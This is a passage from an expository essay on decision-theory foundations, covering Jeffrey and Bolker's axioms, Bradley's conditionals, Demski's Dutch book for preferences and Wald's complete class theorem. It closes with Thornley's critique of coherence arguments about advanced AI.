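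Jeffrey's theory has no equivalent of Savage's outcomes. Savage gave "a refreshing swim with friends" as an example of an outcome, but Broome points out that the swim's value depends on the chance of getting cramp, and the value of a swim with cramp depends on the chance of drowning. In Jeffrey's theory, every proposition divides into more specific ones in this way, so its utility always depends partly on beliefs.

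The best-known objection is that the act that would be better news is not always the better act to choose. In Broome's version, you and your twin, who thinks very much as you do, each choose to act nicely or nastily. You get 5 each if both are nice and 1 each if both are nasty. If only one is nasty, that one gets 7 and the other gets 0. Suppose you think there is a 0.9 chance that your twin will choose as you do. Then "I act nicely" has utility 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and "I act nastily" has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. Yet your choice has no influence on your twin's, and you get more by acting nastily whatever your twin does. Broome concludes that the theory may fail as an account of decision but works as an account of which propositions are better than others.

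*Subjective naturalism in decision theory* replies that one can keep Jeffrey's propositions and use a different rule for choosing among them. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, extends Bolker's theorem to preferences *under a supposition*, which allows a rule that considers only what an act causes. Joyce also discusses an agent who is certain what it will do. If the walker is certain that they will take the umbrella, "I leave it" has probability 0 and the formula leaves its utility undefined, so the walker can no longer compare the alternatives they have rejected. Joyce therefore uses conditional probabilities that are defined even when the condition has probability 0.

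### Bolker's axioms

Bolker's axioms apply to a set of propositions that contains the negation of each member and the disjunction ("or") of any of its members. The agent ranks all of them except the contradiction. Every proposition the agent ranks must divide into narrower ones, so the set is infinite. The ranking is complete, transitive and continuous in a technical sense, and it satisfies two further axioms.

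*Averaging* concerns mutually exclusive propositions A and B. If the agent prefers A to B, it must rank "A or B" strictly between them, and if it is indifferent between A and B, it must be indifferent between either one and "A or B". This resembles von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which also puts a mixture between its parts. But independence covers mixtures with any chances, while the probabilities of A and B fix their weights in "A or B", so Broome considers averaging much weaker.

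*Impartiality* is easiest to understand as a test of equal probability. Suppose A, B and C are mutually exclusive, A and B have utility 0, and C has utility 1 and probability 0.2. If A and B also have probability 0.2, then "A or C" and "B or C" both have utility 0.5. If B had probability 0.3 instead, "B or C" would have utility 0.4. So if an agent is indifferent between A and B, but not between either of them and C, we can test whether it considers A and B equally probable. It does if it is also indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C". Impartiality requires this last indifference to hold when C is replaced with any other proposition incompatible with both A and B.

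Averaging alone doesn't guarantee this. An agent could give A a weight of 0.2 in every combination, but give B a weight of 0.2 when combining it with something better and 0.1 when combining it with something worse. "A or C" and "B or C" would then both have utility 0.5. But if D has utility −1 and a weight of 0.2, "A or D" would have utility −0.5 and "B or D" would have utility −0.67. The agent still satisfies averaging, because the utility of every combination lies between the utilities of its parts.

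Bolker (1998) describes the general pattern in *The Logic of Decision*, a talk at a symposium in Jeffrey's honour. If a utility scale satisfies averaging, then for each level *x* there is an additive function that is negative for propositions better than *x*, positive for worse ones and zero for those at *x*. Impartiality holds if and only if all these functions have the form *xP*(A) − *Q*(A), with the same *P* and *Q* for every *x*. Here *P* is the probability, and *Q* is the product of probability and utility.

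Bolker's theorem states that if the ranking satisfies the axioms, there are a probability function *P* and an additive function *Q*, which may take negative values, such that A is at least as good as B if and only if *Q*(A)/*P*(A) is at least *Q*(B)/*P*(B). The quotient *Q*(A)/*P*(A) is the utility of A. Every proposition except the contradiction has positive probability, because adding a proposition of probability 0 to A would leave A's utility unchanged, which would violate the averaging axiom if the two differ in value.

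Jeffrey said the impartiality axiom was there "because we need it". Broome objects that we can explain the axiom only by assuming that utilities average by probability, which is what the theorem is meant to prove, but he adds that Savage's P4 has the same fault. Bolker called impartiality a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". If Bolker is right, Jeffrey's theory avoids Savage's impossible acts but still needs something to measure probability against.

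### Two sets of beliefs for one ranking

Even with impartiality, the ranking doesn't determine the probabilities. Suppose rain and no rain each have probability 0.5, with utilities −1 and 1. The ranking is the same if rain has probability 0.25 and utility −2, and no rain has probability 0.75 and utility 2/3. We can check this on more propositions by dividing each kind of weather in two.

| Weather | Probability | Utility | New probability | New utility |
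|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downpour | 0.25 | −1.5 | 0.0625 | −6 |
| Light rain | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.1875 | −0.67 |
| Dull but dry | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.4 |
| Fine | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.4375 | 0.86 |

We multiply each row's probability by 1 + *U*/2, where *U* is the row's old utility, and divide its utility by the same factor. This leaves each row's product of probability and utility unchanged. Any combination of rows with old utility *U* has new utility *U*/(1 + *U*/2), which rises whenever *U* rises, so the preference order stays the same. For example, the utility of "light rain or dry" goes from 0.5 to 0.4, and that of "downpour or dry" goes from 0.17 to 0.15.

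In general, the permitted changes are

*U*′ = (*aU* + *b*)/(*cU* + *d*) and *P*′ = *P* × (*cU* + *d*),

where *ad* − *bc* is positive, *cU* + *d* is positive for every proposition, and the new probability of a certain truth is 1. If *c* is 0, the change affects only the zero and the unit of utility, as in the other theorems. Any other value of *c* also changes the probabilities.

The two descriptions differ even on whether rain is as likely as dry weather. Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, point out that such disagreement is unavoidable, because any two different probability functions on an infinite domain like this one must order some pair of propositions differently. But the multiplier depends only on a proposition's utility, so two equally good propositions keep the same relative probability under every description, and the agent's preferences always show which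 it thinks more probable. When the propositions differ in value, preferences determine which is more probable only in some cases. In the weather table, for example, the multiplier is 1 + *cU*, which is positive in every row only if *c* lies between −2/3 and 2/3. Within that range, the probability of a downpour is always below 0.5, so the agent must think a downpour less likely than not.

The change of probabilities is impossible if utility has neither an upper nor a lower limit. *cU* + *d* is negative for a bad enough proposition if *c* is positive, and for a good enough one if *c* is negative, so *c* must be 0. Savage's utilities have to be bounded, because otherwise the agent could build a gamble better than any single prize. Jeffrey's agent can't build that gamble, because it can't choose the probabilities of propositions. But it is hard to tell whether an agent's preferences are unbounded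 in this sense. A utility that is unbounded in only one direction always has an equivalent that is bounded in both. Broome notes that unbounded preferences have no best or worst proposition, but that some bounded ones don't either, and finds Jeffrey's exact condition "intuitively opaque".

### Probability and value as directions

In *Probability is real and value is complex*, Demski (2018) represents these changes geometrically, an approach he credits to the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant. He draws each proposition as an arrow from the origin that goes *P* to the right and *Q* up, so its utility is its slope. When A and B exclude each other, the arrow for "A or B" is the sum of the arrows for A and B. If we rotate all the arrows by the same angle, they stay in the same order as long as none of them passes the vertical. Reading *P* and *Q* off the original axes then gives a different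 probability function and different utilities.

In Demski's example, an agent chooses between a left path and a right path without knowing which of two equally likely worlds it is in. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the left path leads to a swamp and the right path to a fairly nice village. The table shows the effect of a 30° turn, with the new probabilities rescaled to sum to 1.

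| World and path | Probability | Utility | New probability | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, left path | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| Left World, right path | 0.25 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Right World, left path | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Right World, right path | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.51 |

The agent prefers the left path under both descriptions, by 0.25 to −0.25 under the first and by 0.97 to 0.29 under the second. But under the second, taking the left path is evidence for Right World, which has a probability of about 0.75 given the left path and 0.31 given the right. One reader asked how the agent's choice could be correlated with a hidden fact about the world. Demski agreed this was weird, but said it follows from the axioms.

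Demski concludes that probability and utility are inseparable and have no meaning in isolation. He suggests we might think of an agent's probability for a world as a measure of how much it cares about what happens there. This goes further than the theorem, which shows only that preferences among propositions don't separate probability from utility. Other evidence might, such as what the agent says about rain. Probability and utility also aren't fully interchangeable, because probabilities can't be negative. All the arrows must therefore lie on one side of some line through the origin, and the probability axis is at right angles to that line. If utilities are unbounded in both directions, there is only one such line.

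In a later comment, Demski drew the more modest lesson that an agent can have an expected value for every proposition without a utility function over complete descriptions of the world. He thinks this is closer to how people reason, since they can compare events fairly easily but can hardly compare whole worlds.

### Bradley's conditional prospects

Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, makes the probabilities unique by giving the agent more to rank. The additions are conditionals, such as "if it rains, the rain will be light". One of Savage's acts is then a set of conditionals, one for each state. If utility is measured from a zero at the certain truth, the utility of "if it rains, G, and if it doesn't, H" is

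*P*(rain) × *U*(rain and G) + *P*(dry) × *U*(dry and H).

The weight on the first term is the probability of rain, however unlikely G is. This is what separates the two descriptions of the weather. Compare these two prospects:

- If it rains, the rain will be light, and if it doesn't, the day will be dull.
- If it rains, there will be a downpour, and if it doesn't, the day will be fine.

With the original numbers, both have utility 0, so the agent is indifferent. With the new numbers, the first has utility 0.25 × (−0.67) + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.13 and the second has utility 0.25 × (−6) + 0.75 × 0.86 = −0.86, so the agent prefers the first. Joining the same propositions with "or" doesn't distinguish the two sets of numbers, because "light rain or dull" and "downpour or fine" have utility 0 under both. Bradley proves that a ranking of conditional prospects that meets his axioms determines a single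 probability function, and determines utility up to the usual choice of scale.

In Bradley's theory, Savage's rule holds for prospects built with "if" and Jeffrey's for those built with "or", so Bradley regards Savage's and Jeffrey's theories as parts of one. His agent also doesn't have to rank acts that yield an outcome in a state where that outcome is impossible.

A drawback of Bradley's theory is its unusual logic. Bradley takes the degree of belief in "if it rains, the rain will be light" to be the probability of light rain given rain. David Lewis and others proved that this equality can't hold in general if conditionals obey ordinary logic and degrees of belief in them obey the ordinary laws of probability. Bradley therefore gives conditionals a weaker logic and applies the laws of probability in full only to propositions without an "if".

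Joyce prefers to add information about belief directly, by having the agent rank propositions by confidence as well as by preference. If the agent is equally confident in rain and dry weather, that rules out the second description. This remedy is simpler, but the resulting theorem no longer derives belief from preference alone. Joyce thinks it is a mistake in any case to reduce the laws of rational belief to the laws of rational desire.

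### A Dutch book for preferences

In *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* (2017), Demski tries to justify Jeffrey's theory without relying on the plausibility of its axioms. He asks which preferences among propositions a bookie could exploit. The agent must choose at least one option from any set it is offered, which Demski considers a decent justification for completeness.

Demski adds money and *contracts* to make exploitation possible. Each contract pays a fixed sum if a particular proposition is true. A *prospect* consists of a proposition, an amount of money and a collection of contracts. Demski assumes that more money is better, that the agent will pay some amount for anything it strictly prefers, and that enough money can outweigh any preference. He also assumes that the agent values each contract independently of its other contracts and its money. He shows that any preferences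 among propositions can be extended to prospects in a way that satisfies these assumptions, provided that money comes in infinite and infinitesimal amounts as well as ordinary ones.

The bookie chooses the prospect that the agent holds at the start of the game. The bookie then makes a series of offers, each letting the agent keep what it has or swap it for something else. If the agent is indifferent, the bookie decides. After the offers, the bookie *tests* propositions. If the agent holds A and the bookie tests B, the agent ends up with either "A and B" or "A and not B", and the contracts on B pay out accordingly.

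The agent *regrets* the result if it is no better off than if it had kept its starting prospect, and *strictly* regrets it if it is worse off. When the agent ends with the same proposition it started with, we assume for this comparison that the tests would have come out the same way. When it has traded for a different proposition, the trade may have affected the tests, so the agent regrets the result only if it is no better than anything the starting prospect could have led to. A *generalised Dutch book* is a strategy that leads to regret however the tests turn out, and to strict regret in at least one case.

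Demski compares what the agent ends up with to what it started with, not to what agents with other preferences end up with. Otherwise, a bookie could design the game to reward irrational preferences, and every agent would count as exploitable.

### What the bookie can enforce

Transitivity follows from the usual money pump, but averaging needs a new argument. Suppose a traveller likes a trip to the sea at least as much as a trip to the mountains, but values "the sea or the mountains" above both. The bookie gives them the sea and charges a penny to swap it for "the sea or the mountains". A test then determines which trip they get, and the traveller is a penny worse off than with the sea. If the traveller instead values "the sea or the mountains" below both, the bookie starts them with that and charges a penny to swap it for the mountains. Had they kept it, they would have had one of the two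 trips without paying. In both cases the traveller strictly regrets every result.

Demski defines the *probability* of a proposition as the price of a contract that pays $1 if it is true. The arguments for the laws of probability resemble the ordinary Dutch book arguments. One additional law is that every proposition except the contradiction has a positive probability. The walker who gives away a rain ticket for nothing is vulnerable to this Dutch book but not to the ordinary one, because here a possible loss with no possible gain is enough for regret.

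The *expected-utility* theorem connects these probabilities to the value of propositions. To see why it holds, we can use contracts to make two propositions equally good and then repeat the argument for averaging. Suppose the traveller values the sea at $50, the mountains at $20 and "the sea or the mountains" at $40. While holding "the sea or the mountains", they price a $1 contract on the sea at 40 cents and one on the mountains at 60 cents. The expected value is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 20 = $32, so $40 is too high.

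The bookie starts the traveller with the sea and a debt of $50, a combination the traveller values at zero. The bookie then offers to replace these with "the sea or the mountains" and contracts that require the traveller to pay $50 if it is the sea and $20 if it is the mountains. The traveller prices these obligations at $32, so they value the package at $8 and will pay a dollar for it. After the test, they have either the sea and a debt of $51 or the mountains and a debt of $21, which leaves them a dollar worse off in both cases. If they had valued "the sea or the mountains" at less than $32, the bookie would have traded in the opposite direction.

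Conversely, if probabilities and utilities that obey these laws represent the agent's preferences, then some extension of those preferences to money and contracts is safe from every generalised Dutch book. An agent with these extended preferences never accepts a trade that lowers its expected utility. Every possible case has a positive probability, so a trade that left the agent worse off in some cases and better off in none would lower its expected utility.

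This argument needs neither impartiality nor an infinite set of propositions, because contracts measure probability directly. But it doesn't restore uniqueness, because both descriptions of the weather represent the same ranking, and so by the converse each gives contract prices that no bookie can exploit. The agent would pay 50 cents for a contract on rain under one description and 25 cents under the other, and its preferences among propositions are equally compatible with both prices.

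### Infinitesimal probabilities

Bolker's probabilities and utilities are ordinary real numbers, but Demski's may be infinitely large or small. In the earlier example of a positive integer picked with no number favoured, real-valued probabilities have to be 0 for each number. Demski's agent can't assign 7 a probability of 0, because it would then give away a contract on 7. Its probability for 7 must be an *infinitesimal*, a positive number smaller than 1/*n* for every positive integer *n*.

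Most theories exclude infinitesimals with a continuity axiom. Demski found no way to exploit an agent for violating such an axiom. Caring infinitely more about one thing than another doesn't make an agent exploitable, because it still trades at consistent prices, even if some of them are infinite or infinitesimal.

Pedersen and Alexander (2025), in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, reach a similar result for gambles, which yield an amount of utility in each state. They generalise de Finetti's notion of coherence. In the version relevant here, an agent's preferences are incoherent if it accepts a combination of exchanges that gives it no more utility in any state, and that either gives it less in some state or includes an exchange it wasn't willing to reverse. If the agent ranks every gamble in a suitably rich set, its preferences are coherent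 if and only if expected values in some ordered field containing the real numbers represent them. An ordered field is a number system with the usual arithmetic and a consistent order.

They also show how to construct the numbers. Each is a series such as 3 + 2ε − 5ε², where ε is infinitesimal, and one compares two series by the first term in which they differ. If the number 7 has probability ε, a gamble that pays 3 for certain and 2 more if the number is 7 is worth 3 + 2ε, which is better than a sure 3 but worse than any larger real number. When payoffs are finite, the infinitesimal part therefore only breaks ties between gambles with equal ordinary expected values. Demski likewise thought that infinitesimals were not a very big generalisation in themselves, and had hoped for more.

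Pedersen and Alexander also prove that any coherent preferences, however incomplete, have a coherent extension to more gambles. This supports Bradley's proposal to require only that preferences be extendible. But the payoffs of their gambles are measured on a utility scale fixed in advance. Their theorem therefore justifies the number system but does not derive utility from a ranking of propositions, which is what Demski tried to do.

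### Imagined bets and real decisions

Demski had doubts about his argument from the start. He had added assumptions about money when his proofs needed them, and wondered whether slightly different definitions would have led to a different decision theory. He was also uneasy that the agent treats each offer as if it were the only one, so it can't notice a money pump and stop trading. In a comment, he describes the economist John Quiggin's alternative, in which the bookie must keep all earlier offers open. This blocks the money-pump argument for transitivity, although other constraints on preferences remain.

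A deeper problem is that the agent may have no interest in money or contracts. Demski treats them as imaginary additions to the propositions the agent understands. If the agent's answers about them are exploitable, he shows it the Dutch book and expects it to revise its actual preferences. But he admits that an agent may find this convincing only if the imagined bets resemble situations it believes it could face. He suggests the argument might work if the agent cares about one real thing more or less independently of everything else. That thing could then serve as money, and the agent's trades in it would constrain its other preferences.

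A year later Demski rejected this whole approach. In *Complete Class* (2018), he argues that there is no purely consequentialist reason to constrain real decisions to be consistent with thought experiments. He writes that belief isn't the same as willingness to bet, and he sides with those who take a Dutch book only as a sign of inconsistency. He still thinks that bets can help persuade people to use probabilities. The criticism is stronger against his own argument than against the ordinary Dutch book, since people do sometimes bet on the weather, but nobody trades propositions with a bookie for infinitesimal sums. He turned next to the complete class theorem, which involves only the options in the decision the agent actually faces.

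## The complete class theorem: a prior derived from undominated policies

A policy is dominated if another policy does at least as well in every state and better in some state. The complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s, states that in the finite case every undominated policy maximises expected utility for some prior. An agent with a dominated policy can simply switch to a better one, whereas a Dutch book exposes an agent's fault by taking its money. In *Complete Class*, Demski counts this in the theorem's favour, because one can correct the agent by helping it instead of exploiting it.

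### Four policies for a barometer

Suppose the walker looks at a barometer before deciding about the umbrella. In the earlier table, the barometer falls on three wet days in four and on one dry day in six. A policy specifies what to do after each reading, so there are four non-random policies. The table shows each policy's average utility in each kind of weather.

| Policy | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
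| Always take the umbrella | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Take it if the barometer is falling | 0.525 | 0.95 |
| Take it if the barometer is steady | 0.175 | 0.75 |
| Never take it | 0 | 1 |

Taking the umbrella only when the barometer is steady is a dominated policy, because taking it only when the barometer is falling does better in both kinds of weather. The other three policies are undominated, which statisticians call *admissible*, and each is best for some prior. Following the barometer is best if the prior probability of rain is between about 0.09 and 0.59. Always taking the umbrella is best above that range, and never taking it is best below it.

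The best policy for a prior also follows Bayes' rule. A policy's expected utility is a sum over the possible readings, so the best policy takes the action with the highest posterior expected utility for each reading. If the prior probability of rain is 0.4, the posterior is 0.75 after a falling barometer and 0.17 after a steady one. The umbrella is worth taking when the probability of rain is above 0.3, so the walker takes it only when the barometer is falling.

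A set of policies is a *complete class* if every policy outside the set is dominated by one inside it, so an agent loses nothing by ignoring the rest. *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) credits Wald with showing in 1947 that in many problems the set of policies that are optimal for some prior is a complete class.

### Why the theorem needs random choices

Demski gives an example with two states and four options, one of which we can ignore because the other three all dominate it. Those three are worth (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1), where the numbers are the utilities in the first and second states. Neither (1, 10) nor (10, 1) dominates (2, 2), since each is worth only 1 in one of the states.

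Yet no prior makes (2, 2) the best option. If the first state has probability *p*, then (1, 10) has an expected utility of 10 − 9*p*, which is more than 2 when *p* is less than 8/9. The expected utility of (10, 1) is 1 + 9*p*, which is more than 2 when *p* is greater than 1/9. Every *p* meets at least one of these conditions, so at least one of these options is always better than (2, 2).

The theorem would therefore be false if agents could not randomize. But an agent can toss a fair coin to decide between (1, 10) and (10, 1). This gives an average of 5.5 in each state, which dominates (2, 2).

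### The hyperplane proof

With *n* states, each policy corresponds to a point with *n* coordinates. Mixing two policies can produce any point on the line segment between their points, so the achievable points form a convex set. In Demski's example this set is a triangle, and its upper-right edge runs from (1, 10) to (10, 1).

If *x* is the point of an undominated policy, none of the points that would dominate it is achievable. Those points lie above *x*, to the right of it, or both. They form a convex set, and so do the achievable points, so a hyperplane through *x* separates the two sets, as in the proofs about contracts and about choosing a successor. The arrow at right angles to the hyperplane gives one weight for each state. No weight can be negative, because the dominating points extend without limit along every coordinate, and a negative weight would put distant ones on the wrong side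 of the hyperplane. The weights, scaled to add up to 1, are a prior. Every achievable point lies on the hyperplane or on the side opposite the dominating points, so no policy has a higher expected utility under this prior than the policy at *x*.

If the agent mixes (1, 10) and (10, 1), the line must run along the edge of the triangle, which gives each state a probability of ½. If the agent chooses (10, 1), which is a corner, the line can pivot, and any *p* of at least ½ fits. An undominated policy therefore often fits a range of priors.

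### States with probability zero

Demski first claimed that the prior would give every state a positive probability. A reader replied with a counterexample in which someone forecasts the probability that a coin lands heads and is penalized by the squared error. Answering 0 is undominated, because every other answer incurs a penalty if the coin lands tails. But if heads has even a 0.01 chance, the expected penalty is 0.01 for answering 0 and 0.0099 for answering 0.01. So 0 is the best answer only if heads has probability 0. The proof did not cover hyperplanes parallel to an axis, which give a state no weight.

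Demski corrected the theorem to allow such priors, but suspected that his original claim still held when the number of actions is finite. It does hold with finitely many states, observations and actions. Because *x* is undominated, no policy at least as good as *x* in every state has a larger total utility, summed over the states. By the duality theorem of linear programming, we can drop the restriction to policies at least as good as *x* if we increase each state's weight from 1 by a suitable nonnegative amount. So *x* maximises a weighted sum in which every weight is at least 1, and rescaling these weights gives a prior that is positive everywhere. For example, a forecaster who may answer only in whole percentages should answer 0 even when the probability of heads is positive, if it is below half a per cent.

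The converse also depends on positive probabilities. If a prior gives every state positive probability, a dominating policy would have higher expected utility, so a policy that maximises expected utility must be undominated. But someone certain of dry weather could choose an option worth (0, 1) over one worth (0.5, 1) without losing expected utility, even though the second dominates the first. *On Experiments* (2025) and Demski's corrected version both state that a policy is undominated if and only if it is optimal for some prior, which this example contradicts. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) avoids the mistake by guaranteeing that optimal policies are undominated only for priors that give every state positive probability.

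The theorem is weaker when there are infinitely many states. Under the conditions in *Bayes with No Shame*, an admissible policy may be only a limit of policies that are each optimal for some prior. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) notes that without compactness, the policies that are optimal for some prior generally don't form a complete class. Compactness fails when an unknown quantity could be any real number.

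Estimating such a quantity from one measurement is a standard example. Suppose the measurement error has a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the penalty is the squared error of the estimate. Reporting the measurement unchanged is undominated, but no prior makes it optimal, because any prior gives some reason to adjust the measurement. With a bell-shaped prior whose standard deviation is 10, the best estimate lies about 1 per cent of the way from the measurement to the centre of the prior, and it reduces the expected penalty from 1 to about 0.99. The improvement shrinks towards zero as the prior widens, so reporting the measurement unchanged is optimal only in the limit of ever wider priors.

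### Does the theorem assume probability?

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky offers Wald's complete class theorem as a foundation for probability. He wants to prove first that an agent who avoids dominated strategies must multiply utilities by some set of numbers, and only then to call those numbers probabilities. He illustrates this with money pumps and bets but says the theorem is the real argument. He admits that he doesn't know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration.

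A reader objected that the proper foundation is Savage's theorem, because Wald's theorem starts from real-valued losses and so seems to assume probability. Savage's continuity axiom is at least a direct statement about an agent's preferences, whereas it is unclear what conditions an agent must meet for real numbers to represent its losses. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* similarly objects that Wald's theorem assumes an agent who already has a utility function and always wants more utility.

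Yudkowsky is right that the theorem derives the probabilities of the states. But it takes three other things as given: the utilities, the chance of each observation in each state, and the chances used in random choices. The last of these is the most serious for a foundation. In Demski's example, 5.5 is only an average. An agent who tosses the coin ends up with either 1 or 10, and 1 is worse than the 2 it could have had. If we treat the result of the toss as part of the state, the comparison changes:

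| Option | First state, heads | First state, tails | Second state, heads | Second state, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (10, 1) on heads, (1, 10) on tails | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Neither option now dominates the other. The theorem therefore excludes (2, 2) only for an agent who already values a coin toss at its expected utility. Like Anscombe and Aumann's theorem, it uses known chances to derive unknown ones.

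### Demski's attempt to remove the assumptions

Demski agrees that a foundation for probability shouldn't assume any probabilities, and tries to remove all three assumptions.

He removes the chances of observations by making the observation part of the state. This gives four states, such as "rain with a steady barometer", and each determines what the barometer shows. This works, but the theorem then excludes much less. Taking the umbrella only when the barometer is steady is no longer dominated, because it does better than the sensible policy whenever the barometer is misleading. No policy is dominated, since any change in the walker's response to a reading helps in one kind of weather and hurts in the other. Each policy is optimal for some prior, and these priors include some on which a steady barometer is a sign of rain.

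*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) finds the same result in a practical problem, where a policymaker uses a study's data to decide whether to introduce a treatment. If the study measures the relevant effect directly, apart from random error, a 1956 theorem by Samuel Karlin and Herman Rubin shows that any rule other than "treat if the result is above a certain threshold" is dominated. But if the study only puts bounds on the effect, every rule is undominated. When the bounds include both benefit and harm, a rule that treats more often does better if the treatment helps and worse if it harms. The policymaker therefore needs a further criterion, such as maximizing worst-case welfare.

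To avoid assuming numerical utilities, Demski asks only that the agent rank lotteries within each state, and applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to those rankings. This brings in their axioms, so he next tries to derive one of them, independence, from the avoidance of dominated policies. He does this by making coin tosses part of the state. Suppose the agent prefers L to M but plans to take M if a coin lands heads. Switching to L improves the outcome if the coin lands heads and changes nothing if it lands tails.

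Whether this argument succeeds depends on how finely we divide the states. The agent with Allais's preferences plans to keep a gamble on $2,500 if the winning ticket is among the first 34, but would prefer a sure $2,400 after learning that it is. This plan is dominated if "one of the first 34 tickets" is a single state, but not if each ticket is a separate state, because keeping the gamble pays $100 more on 33 of the 34 tickets. A defender of Allais's preferences can therefore accept the ban on dominated policies and insist on the finer division.

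Finally, Demski replaces the given chances with the coins themselves, using a theorem by the economist Marcus Pivato. He also drops the continuity axiom, so some utilities may be infinite. Probabilities don't appear in Pivato's theorem, but it requires that swapping what the agent gets under two coin results never changes the ranking. An agent who never cares which side of a coin wins the prize treats the two sides as equally probable, so this assumption has the same role as the fair coin that measured the walker's belief in rain. The theorem also requires *separability*, a condition much like Savage's sure-thing principle.

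Demski presents this part only as a sketch. If the details work out, the theorem no longer needs numerical probabilities as an input, which is progress. But it still needs a judgement that some events are equally probable, along with a form of independence, so ruling out dominated policies doesn't produce probability by itself.

### Different priors for different problems

A policy can be optimal for a prior even if the agent didn't use that prior to choose it. A reader made this point about group decisions, where a bargaining procedure may reach an outcome that maximises some weighted sum of utilities even though nobody chose the weights. The reader added that the point also applies to priors, and Demski basically agreed.

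Suppose an agent always maximises its average utility in the worst state. Its options are (1, 10) and (10, 1), where each pair lists the utilities in two states. It tosses a fair coin to choose and averages 5.5 in each state, which maximises expected utility only under a prior that gives each state a probability of ½. If (10, 1) improves to (19, 1), the agent chooses (19, 1) with probability ⅓ and averages 7 in each state. That choice maximises expected utility only under a prior that gives the first state a probability of ⅓. The agent learned nothing about the states from one problem to the next, so these priors can't both be its belief.

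The theorem still gives grounds to criticise this agent if a single policy has to cover both problems. Suppose a fair coin, unrelated to the state, determines which problem the agent will face. Its two separate solutions give it an average of 6.25 in each state. It would average 7 in each state if it always chose (1, 10) in the first problem and chose (19, 1) with a chance of ⅔ in the second. That policy is optimal for a single prior of ⅓. This is a good argument for using the same prior in different problems, although it again relies on a coin with a known chance.

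### Beliefs, votes or caring

The proof doesn't require the states to be possibilities that the agent is uncertain about. Demski replaces them with people, so that (10, 1) gives 10 to one person and 1 to another. A group decision is undominated if no alternative is better for someone and worse for nobody. The same hyperplane gives each person a weight, and the group's decision maximises the weighted sum of their utilities. This is close to the economist John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism. A group that chooses (10, 1) over (1, 10) gives the first person at least half the total weight, and this weight measures influence over the decision. A reader noted that the argument doesn't require the weights to be equal. Demski replied that the theorem about states likewise supports only "some" prior, and that fair or evenly spread weights need a separate argument.

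In *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch considers people who also disagree about the facts. Under an undominated policy, their weights change by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. If two people start with equal weights and assign rain probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their weights become 0.75 and 0.25 after it rains. Both accept this in advance because each expects to gain. The weights behave like both beliefs and votes. Demski concedes that the scheme may be too harsh, since someone who has lost all influence has no reason to go on cooperating.

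Some writers on *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent chooses one policy in advance and keeps to it whatever it observes, don't use probabilities. One of them uses only a utility function over combined outcomes, each of which specifies what happens in every possible world. For example, "1 in the first world and 10 in the second" is a single outcome with a single utility. If that utility is a weighted sum over the worlds, we can call the weights either a prior or a *caring measure*, which describes how much the agent cares about each world. The agent makes the same choices under either description.

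However, the utility of a combined outcome need not be a weighted sum. Suppose an agent values a combined outcome at the lower of its two numbers. It then values (2, 2) at 2 and the coin toss between (1, 10) and (10, 1) at 1, because one world gets only 1 whichever way the coin lands. This agent therefore chooses the option that the theorem excludes, and by its own standards it loses nothing. To get a prior, we have to assume that the agent values what happens in each world separately.

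Even then, as with Savage's theorem, the weights are beliefs only if the utilities in different states share a scale. Demski's repair applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem within each state, which leaves the unit of utility in each state arbitrary. An agent who chooses (10, 1) over (1, 10) must give the first state a probability of at least ½. If we multiply every utility in the second state by 10, the same choice requires a probability of at least 10/11.

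### Thornley's objection

Writers on AI risk have used Wald's theorem, among others, to argue that advanced AI systems will look like maximisers of expected utility, because any other agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies and advanced systems won't. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley answers that no theorem establishes the first claim. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker don't mention dominated strategies, and Dutch book theorems constrain only beliefs. Wald's theorem does concern dominated policies, but it assumes that the agent can completely and transitively rank what it might get in each state, so it doesn't apply to an agent whose preferences have gaps.

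A gap in preferences differs from indifference. A walker who is indifferent between two umbrellas will prefer either of them once it comes with an extra dollar. A walker who can't compare a family heirloom umbrella with a new raincoat may still be unable to compare them when the raincoat comes with a dollar. This walker might swap the heirloom for the raincoat, and later swap the raincoat for the same heirloom with a torn handle. Neither swap goes against a preference, but together they leave the walker worse off. Thornley proposes a rule against choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down, so the walker refuses the second swap. Refusing doesn't go against a preference either, because the walker doesn't prefer the torn umbrella to the raincoat.

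Gustafsson replied that this is a form of resolute choice. At the second swap the undamaged heirloom is no longer on offer, so it shouldn't affect what the walker does. Thornley answered that the argument about AI is a prediction, so its proponents must show that advanced systems won't follow his rule, not just that the rule is irrational. That seems right, since a designer could build a system that remembers what it has turned down.

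Yudkowsky offered to supply the missing theorem. When the agent can't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction completes a money pump, and he expected the agent not to object, since it has no preference between them. But an agent that follows Thornley's rule objects to the one swap that would complete the pump.

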